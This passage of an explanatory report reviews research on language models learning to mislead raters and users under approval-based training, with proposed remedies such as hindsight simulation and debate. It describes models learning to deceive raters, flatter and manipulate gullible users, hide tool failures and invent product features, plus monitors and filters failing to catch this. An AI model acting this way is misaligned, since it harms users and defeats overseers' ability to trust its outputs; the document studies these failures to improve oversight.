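Chandna, Fluri and Carroll made the most serious challenge to the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, for which they reviewed the study's code and repeated part of the experiment. They accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but doubt the experiment shows that an ordinary training process produces this result.

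Their main objection concerns the reading questions. The reward model was given the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. It therefore had no way to check whether quotations were real and could only reward arguments for seeming right. The model in training was given only the first 482 tokens of the story, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still settled the question. GPT-4o classified 88.6 per cent of the shortened training stories and 86.4 per cent of the shortened test stories as not settling it. Training on such stories gives a model little opportunity to become more accurate, but it can still learn to argue better. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, each model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent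 of the time.

The shortened stories probably still contained useful clues. GPT-4o judged whether the text settled the question unambiguously, and a passage that doesn't can still improve a guess. Correctness also rose in the control run that rewarded correct answers. But the training score gave the model no incentive to use whatever clues remained.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern for the general reward model, in which the training score rose and accuracy fell somewhat. They then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also had the model in training reason before answering, and gave the reward model clearer instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 per cent to about 72 per cent during training, and the training score rose too.

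In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions, but some stories were again missing or shortened. Accuracy stayed close to chance. They report that reward hacking disappeared here too, but they define it as a rising score with falling accuracy. Under the three-curve test, a rising score with flat accuracy would already be a reason to bring in raters. The run with full stories is much stronger evidence for their case.

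The re-examination repeated only one of the three set-ups and included no human raters, so it has no approval curve. It also changed several things at once and didn't separate the effect of the newer model from that of the new instructions. In the programming experiment, Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They didn't rerun that experiment with these faults corrected, but write that they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of its result. The re-examination therefore gives less reason to doubt the 18.3-point rise in false approvals of programs than the 24.1-point rise for reading.

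Wen and colleagues replied that the weak supervision was deliberate, since real raters with limited time can't check a long article and earlier debate experiments had also kept the story from the judge. They said shortening texts is common in popular training software, and that they had never instructed, trained or rewarded the model to deceive people. Chandna and colleagues pointed out that judges in the earlier experiments had a tool that verified quotations, and in some conditions heard an opposing debater. They also complained that the paper never mentions that the story was missing. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them, but a reader could easily miss that.

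The critics have the better argument on the reading task. The raters in the human study could at least search the passage for a quotation, but the reward model that stood in for people like them scored answers without ever seeing the passage. A developer who noticed this would fix it. Once the model being trained could find the right answer, it could earn reward by being accurate, and it learned to do so.

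The faulty set-up is still informative about tasks that are beyond both the model and its judge. On those tasks, too, the model can't find the right answer and the judge can't check it, and developers can't fix this by supplying a missing story. The comparison isn't exact, because a human judge of a hard task usually catches some errors, while this reward model could catch only those that showed in the argument itself. The rise of 24.1 points shows that a model trained in this way can mislead people, but it shouldn't be used to forecast the effects of ordinary training.

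### Simulated users and the gullible two per cent

Besides using paid raters, developers train models on feedback from users, often a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply. This feedback is free, plentiful and closely tied to whether customers come back. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what training on it could do. Micah Carroll also helped re-examine the reading experiment.

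Language models played the users. In most of the experiments, one copy of Llama 3 8B acted as the assistant and another rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the assistant on both, and repeated the process with new conversations. Before this training, the assistant was an ordinary safety-trained model that behaved well in almost every case.

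| Situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | To agree strongly with the user's politics, however extreme |

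Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considered selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for tickets, and the trained assistant called the plan clever. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

At first every simulated user rewarded such replies. That is plausible for the failed booking, because no user can see what the tool returned, but many people with a gambling problem would mark down an assistant that encouraged their gambling. The researchers therefore made most users in the habit conversations sensible and a few gullible. When just 2 per cent were gullible, the assistant still learned to encourage their habits while behaving properly with everybody else, which earned it the highest possible reward.

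The assistant could tell users apart because each conversation began with notes about the person, and the notes on gullible users described them as easily led. The researchers suspected that this made the task too easy, so they tried other cues with equal numbers of gullible and other users. When the only difference was that gullible users liked red and the others liked blue, the assistant learned whom to target even faster. When the notes and opening messages were identical, it had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It often misjudged, behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gullible users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

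The three-curve test uses averages, so it can miss this kind of targeting. Even if the assistant goes from never misleading gullible users to always misleading them, correctness across all users drops by at most 2 points. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 per cent chance of seeing none with a gullible user. The developer needs separate curves for different groups of users, but the favourite-colour experiment shows that the assistant may target a group nobody would think to separate.

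Standard evaluations also missed the problem. The trained assistants often scored about the same as the original model on tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the difference vanished when only 2 per cent of users were gullible. These tests use prompts unlike the training conversations, so they may never contain the cue that triggers the behaviour. Another model could detect the harm in the training conversations themselves, at least where it was blatant. Developers would do better to inspect training conversations that received unusually high ratings.

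The researchers also had one assistant write out private reasoning before it replied. This reasoning almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to manipulate users for their supposed benefit. Training had not included any such reasoning, so rewarding the replies had also changed how the assistant justified them. Reading the reasoning might expose some manipulation, but a monitor that trusted the stated motive would find no problem.

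### What happened when the researchers tried to fix it

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this made up 75 per cent of the data, it did little to stop the assistant encouraging harmful habits. But it improved the assistant's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the fix had worked.

They then used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best.

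In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the assistant from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The assistant learned instead to raise doubts about the trip, such as by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder to detect than a false claim, which would have come to light when the user arrived without a ticket. A user who gave up the trip would never learn that the tool had failed, and nobody would have reason to investigate. The filter let many of these replies through, even though it had access to the error message and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

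In the conversations about habits and politics, the filter removed most of the blatant harm, but the assistant still became harmful after training only on borderline conversations that had passed. Removing the worst examples doesn't help much if the remaining ones all push the model toward the same behavior.

These results show that training can teach a model to identify gullible users, but not how often this would happen. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, the booking tool failed every time, and harmful choices in the advice conversations led to pleasant experiences that raised later ratings. No real people took part, because encouraging addiction in them would be unethical. A small language model told to play a gullible person may be easier to please than any real gullible person.

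### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o, then one of the product's main models, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update was overly flattering because the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

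The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

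Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new model with those of people using the old one. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had no release evaluation for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

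OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later said that decision was "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

For the three-curve test, OpenAI had an approval curve that looked good but no correctness curve for this fault. The closest substitute was the testers' unease. The testers were few and their judgement was subjective, but the model had not been trained on their approval. The A/B tests measured whether users liked the model after training had already made it more likely to please them. When two sources of human judgement disagree, the one the model wasn't trained to satisfy deserves more weight than its sample size suggests.

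OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let qualitative warnings block a release even when A/B tests look good. Both changes address what went wrong. In its earlier account, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This is less convincing, because long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, and users who enjoy flattery may stay satisfied for months.

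The case is limited evidence about what caused the flattery, because the accounts give no figures, present their explanation as an early assessment, and don't describe a comparison run without the new feedback signal. It is still evidence that training on what users like can make a widely used model worse, and that a large developer's checks can miss the problem. The flattery was obvious enough for the company to recognise it in two days, so the case isn't evidence of skilled persuasion, and a subtler fault would have been harder to spot after release.

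### Faults that come with better answers

A fault can grow in training even if raters make no mistakes. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed how this happens when a model's better answers also contain something undesirable. A comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not why, so a reward model may learn to reward the undesirable feature.

Suppose a reward model scores an answer as aq + bk, where q is the answer's quality and k is 1 if it contains some irrelevant keyword and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that in every comparison the better answer is one unit higher in quality and is the only one with the keyword, so it scores a + b higher. If raters choose it 88 per cent of the time, the fitted value of a + b is 2, but a could be 2 and b 0, or both could be 1. If b ends up above zero, training will add the keyword to answers that don't need it.

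To test this, the researchers trained a small model so that, for prompts containing the words "can you", it gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 stood in for human raters and ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41 per cent of comparisons, the preferred answer mentioned "AI" and the rejected one did not, while the reverse happened in 0.12 per cent. With human raters, the figures were 36 per cent and 1.3 per cent.

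When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword 79 per cent of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with it 77 per cent of the time. Despite GPT-4.1's preference, the share of answers containing the keyword rose from 19 per cent to nearly 100 per cent after reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 16 answers, without further training, raised it from 20 to 60 per cent. Hahm and colleagues found that choosing among answers also amplified sexist claims, promotion of brands such as Tesla, and statements about the model preserving itself.

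The fault grew from 11 to 33 per cent of answers even when its link with quality was weak, and stopped growing only when the link had practically gone. Reward models from elsewhere amplified it too, even though they penalised the keyword, because the answers containing it were better. Training two other models, which had no such habit, on the tainted comparisons raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 10 to 21 per cent in one and from 11 to 15 per cent in the other. Developers who reuse old comparisons could inherit faults in the same way.

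None of the remedies worked without a drawback. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features limited the keyword to 59 and 67 per cent of answers, but the trained models beat the original only 64 and 70 per cent of the time. With a third design, the trained model won more than 90 per cent of comparisons, but every answer contained the keyword. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model did not substantially suppress the fault until the fifth round, when gains in quality also slowed. The researchers could sometimes detect the problem because the model's answers fell into two distinct clusters, but this check gave false alarms on 56 per cent of the prompts without the trigger.

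Hahm and colleagues had to train the link between quality and the fault into their model, and they leave open whether such links arise naturally. One could arise if, on easy tasks, a model's right answers came with more confident explanations than its wrong ones. Raters who chose the right answers would also be teaching the reward model to score confident explanations higher, and on harder tasks the model could give such explanations for wrong answers.

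The three-curve test would pass a model like the one in this experiment, because the score, approval and quality all rise. A rater audit wouldn't help either, because the raters were right to prefer the better answers. A developer has to measure each unwanted trait separately, which requires knowing what to look for. One way is to make pairs of answers that differ only in the trait, as Hahm and colleagues did, and check which the reward model prefers. For the booking program, both answers could contain the same code, one with a plain explanation and the other with a confident one.

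### How the evidence differs for paid raters and for users

The evidence that training on approval goes wrong is stronger for users than for paid raters. OpenAI's update affected a model that 500 million people were using each week, and the company named user feedback as a likely cause. The more alarming claim, that a model will single out vulnerable users, is supported only by simulations. The evidence for paid raters is one study in which training a model made people worse at judging its outputs. Its reading results came from a reward model that could not check anything, and its programming results came from a rule the researchers wrote to imitate careless testing.

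Users are also likely to be easier to mislead than paid raters. Nobody asks them to look for errors, and they often rate a response before they find out whether its advice was any good. The model may also have notes about them from earlier conversations. Paid raters have instructions, and a developer can check their accuracy by mixing in tasks with known answers. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. When raters hold conversations with the model, however, what they write gives it clues about them.

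A model's lack of information about its raters protects them less than it might seem. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving a model details about the person it was talking to hardly made it more persuasive. A model that can persuade strangers without such details has little need to identify its rater in advance.

Williams and colleagues also argued that the study by Wen and colleagues probably underestimated how much real users would be misled, because raters are harder to exploit than users. The re-examination weakens that argument. If the model learned to mislead because it was denied the means to answer correctly, the size of the effect is weak evidence about users who can judge a reply from their own knowledge.

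The models trained in these experiments were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and none was nearly as persuasive as the best models in 2026. The fact that a small model learned honest reading from full stories doesn't show that a stronger model won't mislead raters on a task where they can't find the answer. Developers can treat approval from paid raters as evidence on the kinds of task where correctness has risen along with it. A rise in user approval shows only that users like the model, until a measure that doesn't depend on user approval also improves. Most developers have the resources to run the full comparison, since Wen and colleagues needed about 150 hours of human work to cover their three set-ups.

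## Changing what raters see and when they judge

A developer whose raters approve too many wrong outputs can keep using human raters but restrict what the model shows them, give them better evidence or ask for their verdict later. It can also try to make the raters more sceptical or the model less convincing.

### Shorter and slower messages

The mildest restriction is a cap on how much the model writes. A developer might limit explanations to 60 words and, if raters talk to the model, delay each reply to give them time to think of an objection. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI systems to human length and speed, the systems' persuasive effect fell by about 4 points, but they still moved opinions by nearly 10 points.

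Raters may not lose much if the length of explanations is capped. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations that admitted "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, so a cap should leave room for such admissions, which training on approval would tend to remove.

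A 60-word cap doesn't prevent omissions such as the missing nested booking, and it leaves an honest explanation too little room to trace that case step by step. Training under the cap can also favour whichever 60 words convince raters best. The systems in the experiment on length and speed were only told to write less, so the result doesn't show how persuasive a model trained under the cap would become.

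Limiting the length of each message also achieves little if the exchange can go on indefinitely. In an article from MIT Sloan, Harvard researcher Steven Randazzo describes "persuasion bombing", in which a person checks a model's output and the model defends it with escalating rhetoric until the person gives in. Raters avoid this if they see only one explanation and cannot reply.

### Judging the output without its explanation

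A developer can also remove the explanation altogether. The rater of the booking program would get the task, the code without its comments, and somewhere to run it.

This hypothetical example shows the trade:

| | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs that raters approve | 85% | 70% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approve | 45% | 25% |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 1.9 | 2.8 |
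| Share of approved outputs that are right, if half of all outputs are | 65% | 74% |

Raters who see explanations approve 425 of 500 right outputs and 225 of 500 wrong ones. Without explanations, they approve 350 right ones and 125 wrong ones. To get 425 approved right outputs without explanations, the developer needs about 1,214 outputs instead of 1,000, and the raters then approve about 152 wrong ones. Removing explanations is worthwhile if outputs are easy to produce and wrong approvals do a lot of harm.

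However, hiding explanations makes rejections less informative. Raters who see explanations reject 55 per cent of wrong outputs and 15 per cent of right ones, so they are 3.7 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. Without explanations, they reject 75 per cent and 30 per cent, a ratio of only 2.5. Hiding explanations therefore works better for deciding whether to accept an output than for finding faults.

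The larger benefit may come in training. An explanation that no rater sees can't earn reward, so training on these verdicts stops making explanations more convincing. It still rewards making the product itself look better than it is. Wen and colleagues found that training made faulty programs so tangled that raters gave up reading them. Removing the comments wouldn't have helped. In a medical answer or a research report, the argument is most of the product, so removing it leaves raters little to judge.

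Some evidence suggests that explanations raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. The study is small, and predicting a model's answers is a different task from checking them.

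Raters who see no explanation still have their own misconceptions. In one condition of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people saw a model's answers without explanations or sources. They agreed with 67 per cent of the correct answers and 78 per cent of the incorrect ones, so their agreement was slight evidence that an answer was wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, and they don't expect the pattern to hold generally. But developers most want help with hard questions, and hiding the explanation wasn't enough for the hard questions in this study.

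As a compromise, the developer can ask the rater for two verdicts, one before seeing the explanation and one after. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, describe a version of this called cognitive forcing, in which people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. The developer can train on the first verdict and use the second to measure how often explanations change people's minds, and in which direction. This takes more of the rater's time, and the second verdict may understate the effect because people don't like to revise what they have written down.

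### Sources and verified quotations

Raters who aren't shown the AI's explanation need another basis for judging its answer. For a factual answer, this can be the source material. Software can also search the source for the exact words of each quotation in the answer and mark the quotations it finds. Raters can then spot an invented quotation immediately, though not an invented paraphrase.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people recruited online to judge facts that an AI had extracted from three articles on endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it recommended. On average, 30 per cent of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article to help them, another had the three paragraphs that a standard search formula rated closest to the answer, and the third had a language model's explanation of the answer and no article.

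Overall accuracy differed little (86, 83 and 81 per cent), and the differences were not statistically significant. But the groups made different mistakes. If exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong, the accuracy and acceptance rates imply the following:

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers approved | 26% | 19% | 60% |
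| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 3.4 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |

People shown explanations approved almost all the correct answers and most of the wrong ones, and they were no less confident than the other groups. They trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they trusted the AI that supplied the answers more than the other groups did. The explanations reduced accuracy mainly on answers that summarised or listed several things. For one-word answers, such as a location, all three groups were about equally accurate.

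The study probably exaggerates the danger of explanations in one respect. Participants read that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer. A rater who knows that an explanation is advocacy might discount it. The study may also understate the danger, because the explanations came from a fairly small model that nobody had trained to persuade people and that sometimes wrote that the answer was wrong.

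In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a task closer to real rating work. Raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5 per cent of the time. Different groups of raters saw different parts of the fact-checker's work.

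Search results together with word-for-word quotations from web pages helped most. Raters who saw these but not the fact-checker's verdict were right 79.3 per cent of the time when the verdict was right, compared with 71.3 per cent for raters working alone. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0 per cent of the time, against 61.5 per cent alone, so the fact-checker's mistakes did not detectably reduce their accuracy. Adding its reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86 per cent where it was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than those working alone where it was wrong. An earlier fact-checking study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), also found that showing people retrieved passages avoids this over-reliance.

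The instructions in the DeepMind study told raters that each marked quotation was guaranteed to come from the web page, but might still be insufficient or irrelevant. A verified quotation can also mislead through what it leaves out. For example, a model recommending a booking system might accurately quote the manufacturer's claim that it handles overlapping bookings, but omit the next sentence, which says that nested ones need a manual check. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that it is often possible to persuade people without lying, by highlighting only some of the evidence. In such cases, marking the quotation as verified could make the rater more confident in a false conclusion.

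It is therefore safer if the model doesn't choose the evidence. The search formula used by Irons and colleagues isn't designed to get an answer approved, but it looks for paragraphs that share words with the answer, so it can miss a contradiction phrased differently. This seems to have done little harm in their study, since people shown three paragraphs approved too few answers, perhaps because they rejected what they couldn't confirm. A developer can tolerate that error more easily than the approval of too many answers.

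Supplying sources also works only if raters read them. Warren and colleagues gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, with the underlying documents one click away on the same page. Participants named the documents as their most useful source of information in every condition, but used them less when an explanation was also available. In an earlier study they cite, where sources were links to other sites, people clicked on one only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. When Warren and colleagues piloted their own task without a time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers added a five-minute limit, partly to prevent this. A developer who wants raters to check the sources should avoid such a limit.

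### Rating after the outcome

An explanation that could mislead a rater about a future outcome has much less influence once the rater knows the outcome. Someone who has used the booking program for a month knows whether it works. But a training run can't wait a month for each rating, and testing bad medical advice on real patients would be indefensible.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed simulating the consequences instead. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a person first takes the model's advice and acts on it. A second model, the simulator, then generates a plausible outcome, and only after seeing it does the rater give a verdict. If U(s) is how well things turn out for the user when the true situation is s, ordinary feedback and hindsight feedback estimate

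$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

Here b is what the rater believes about the situation after reading the model's text, and P is the simulator's estimate of the situation, made without that text. The model can raise the first quantity by changing b, for example by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks. It can't change P this way, so its advice affects the second quantity only through what the user goes on to do.

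The main experiment simulated an online shop. The user wanted some feature, such as 8K resolution, and could learn about three products only by asking a chatbot, which had a table of their true features. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a product with the feature scored the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scored 1. Language models served as the users, the raters and the simulator. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and trained small Llama models on either immediate or hindsight ratings.

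With immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose throughout training while the true score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight ratings, both rose. Liang and colleagues then tried the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service out of 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
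|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, people who dealt with the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing, yet its first ratings were as high as the honest chatbot's. An ordinary satisfaction survey wouldn't have distinguished the two.

The training effect also carried over a little to other tasks. On one set of tests for made-up facts, the original model scored 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43, and the hindsight version scored 0.50. Its sycophancy rate fell only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667.

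All this depends on how accurate the simulation is. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors give the model no incentive to deceive raters, because the model's text can't alter those errors. That seems right, but training can still exploit a fixed error. Suppose a simulated month at the office never includes a nested booking. The faulty program then runs without trouble, and raters approve it confidently because they think they have seen it work. If the simulator misses one kind of failure in ten, programs that fail in that way earn full reward, and training favours them over programs whose failures show up.

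The protection disappears if the simulator is given the model's explanation, because the explanation may sway its forecasts. It also weakens if training on the ratings changes the simulator as well as the model. Raters also still remember the conversation when they interpret the outcome. In the shop this hardly mattered, because a table of features settled whether a purchase was suitable. A business plan has no such table, and Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of cause and effect will need better simulations than theirs. A developer could check the simulator by comparing its forecasts with real outcomes for a sample of outputs and looking for cases where they are consistently too optimistic.

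Real outcomes can overturn earlier verdicts where they are practical to obtain. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas, some written by experts and some by an AI system. Reviewers scored the ideas before execution and the results afterwards. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and by 0.63 for the human ideas. It also reports that the AI ideas led on expected effectiveness before execution, by 6.00 to 4.83, but trailed afterwards, by 4.13 to 4.78, although the later gap was not statistically significant.

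The AI system started from 4,000 seed ideas per topic and ranked its candidates in an automated tournament. Some of the fall in scores may be what Wentworth predicted in his exchange with Christiano, that selecting ideas for looking good also selects ideas that fool the judge. Another possible cause is that reviewers of untried ideas had to guess how the experiments would turn out. Whatever the cause, a developer who trained on the first set of scores would have rewarded the wrong ideas. Getting the second set took 43 experts, which is too expensive for routine training but perhaps not for checking a sample.

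### Warnings, labels and practice

Telling people that an AI wrote a text does almost nothing to make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy and told them that an AI had written it, that a human expert had, or nothing about its author. Nearly 95 per cent of those given a label believed it, but the label had no significant effect on how far they changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025), however, people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of its arguments, though finding an argument weak could also have made people suspect an AI. In any case, raters already know that they are judging AI output, so a label would tell them nothing new.

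Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do reduces its influence more than labelling it as an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice, one saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its purpose. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the full disclosure. The label gave people little new information, since at least 98 per cent of each group knew they had been talking to an AI.

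Half the effect remained even when people had read the chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the protection may wear off as people get used to the notice, which would happen quickly to a rater who sees it two hundred times a day. In ordinary training, a developer has no such instructions to reveal. The developer could truthfully tell raters that training has rewarded the model for convincing people like them, but the experiment didn't test that notice.

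Less persuasion does not necessarily mean better judgement, either. If a warning halved the effect of explanations in the hypothetical example above, raters would approve 77.5 per cent of right outputs and 35 per cent of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio would be 2.2, which is better than the 1.9 without a warning but worse than the 2.8 from removing the explanation. A warning that made raters suspicious only of right outputs would lead to worse judgement than no warning.

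Studies that combined warnings with known answers have had discouraging results. Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the fact-checker's summaries might mislead and its verdicts might be wrong, but the raters still relied on it too much. The teaching experts in Dong and colleagues' study were also warned, and they disagreed with fewer than half of the planted errors. Neither study had a group without warnings, so the warnings may have helped somewhat.

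Practice improves accuracy more. By a later round of the DeepMind study, raters from the same pool were right 82.7 per cent of the time on their own, up from 75.1 in the first, though weaker raters may have dropped out. By then the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters significantly less accurate than working alone. They had become better at checking facts but could still be misled by a wrong argument, and their own judgement was now more reliable than the advice they followed instead.

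The MIT Sloan article recommends training people to recognise persuasion and having them check facts outside the chat. Checking facts has better support, since it sends people to evidence the model didn't write. A developer can add a warning about persuasion with little effort, but shouldn't rely on it until an audit with known answers shows that the approval rate for wrong outputs has fallen by more than the rate for right ones.

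### Models that are accurate but unconvincing

One forum writer on AI safety has suggested changing the model instead, by training it on human feedback as usual but penalizing it whenever people approve something provably wrong. The writer mainly worries that a well-meaning AI might persuade people of mistaken ethical principles. An AI trained on philosophers' verdicts learns to write arguments that philosophers find persuasive, and there is no clean way to check whether those arguments are correct.

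Suppose an approved right output earns 1 point, an approved wrong output costs k points, and a rejected output earns nothing. With p as the share of outputs that are right, h as the share of those that raters approve and f as the false approval rate, the average reward is

$$R = p\,h - k(1-p)\,f$$

Making wrong outputs more convincing, which ordinary training on approval rewards, costs the model points here. Suppose that confident wording raises the chance of approval equally for right and wrong outputs, and that an output has a chance q of being right. Confident wording then pays only if

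$$q > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With k at 4, the model gains by sounding confident only when it has more than an 80 per cent chance of being right. Its best policy is therefore to let doubtful work look doubtful, which would make a rater's job much easier.

But the developer can apply the penalty only where it can prove an output wrong, and in those cases it could also reward correctness directly, as Wen and colleagues did in their control run. The penalty helps elsewhere only if the habit carries over to questions nobody can settle, such as those in philosophy. A model might instead learn to recognise which tasks have known answers and to be candid on those and persuasive on the rest. It might also hide its persuasive ability during training, which the writer wants to avoid.

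The writer concedes that the idea probably wouldn't work and might increase risk overall. It is a sketch that no experiment has tested. It would also have a drawback if it made a model unconvincing in general, and not just when the model was wrong. Such a model might find the nested-booking fault in someone else's program but fail to persuade the programmer to fix it.

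## Using opposing AI systems to help a human judge

A developer who can't make a model less convincing can set an equally convincing model against it. This is the idea behind debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed in 2018 for training AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided.

### How a debate works

For the booking program, a debate might run like this:

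1. The developer tells one copy of a model to argue that the program is correct and another copy to argue that it is faulty.
2. Each copy writes an opening statement without seeing the other's.
3. Each reads the other's statement and replies, for perhaps three rounds. In some versions the judge can ask questions between rounds.
4. The judge picks a side and gives a level of confidence.
5. If the debate is part of training, the winner earns reward and the loser doesn't.

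The copy attacking the program wins if it finds the nested booking, because the judge can then enter that case and see the result, which nothing the defender writes can change.

All this assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The 2018 proposal made this assumption, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) restates it. Debate encourages honesty under this assumption because a model in training gets more reward by avoiding false claims if its opponents reliably expose them.

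### When both debaters are superhuman persuaders

Two copies of one model are equally skilled, so however persuasive the model becomes, neither side gains an advantage from skill alone. This is the main reason to hope that debate could survive superhuman persuasion. But equal skill helps both sides equally only if the true and false cases are equally good material. A simple formula shows what happens otherwise:

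$$\log\frac{P(\text{right verdict})}{P(\text{wrong verdict})} = c + a\,s$$

Here c is how far the judge leans towards the right answer before reading anything, s is the skill that both debaters share, and a is how much more each unit of skill helps the true side than the false one. Suppose the judge starts undecided (c = 0). If a is 0.5, raising the debaters' skill from 1 to 4 raises the judge's accuracy from 62 to 88 per cent. If a is −0.5, the same increase lowers it from 38 to 12 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how greater persuasive skill could make debate better on one kind of question and worse on another.

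The value of a can be negative if the judge's mistakes favour one side. For example, a judge who already believes that sorting bookings by start time handles every overlap is easier for the defender of the faulty program to persuade. The value can also be negative if the false answer is simple and reassuring while the true one needs three qualifications. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer, which is a stricter test than judges' average accuracy.

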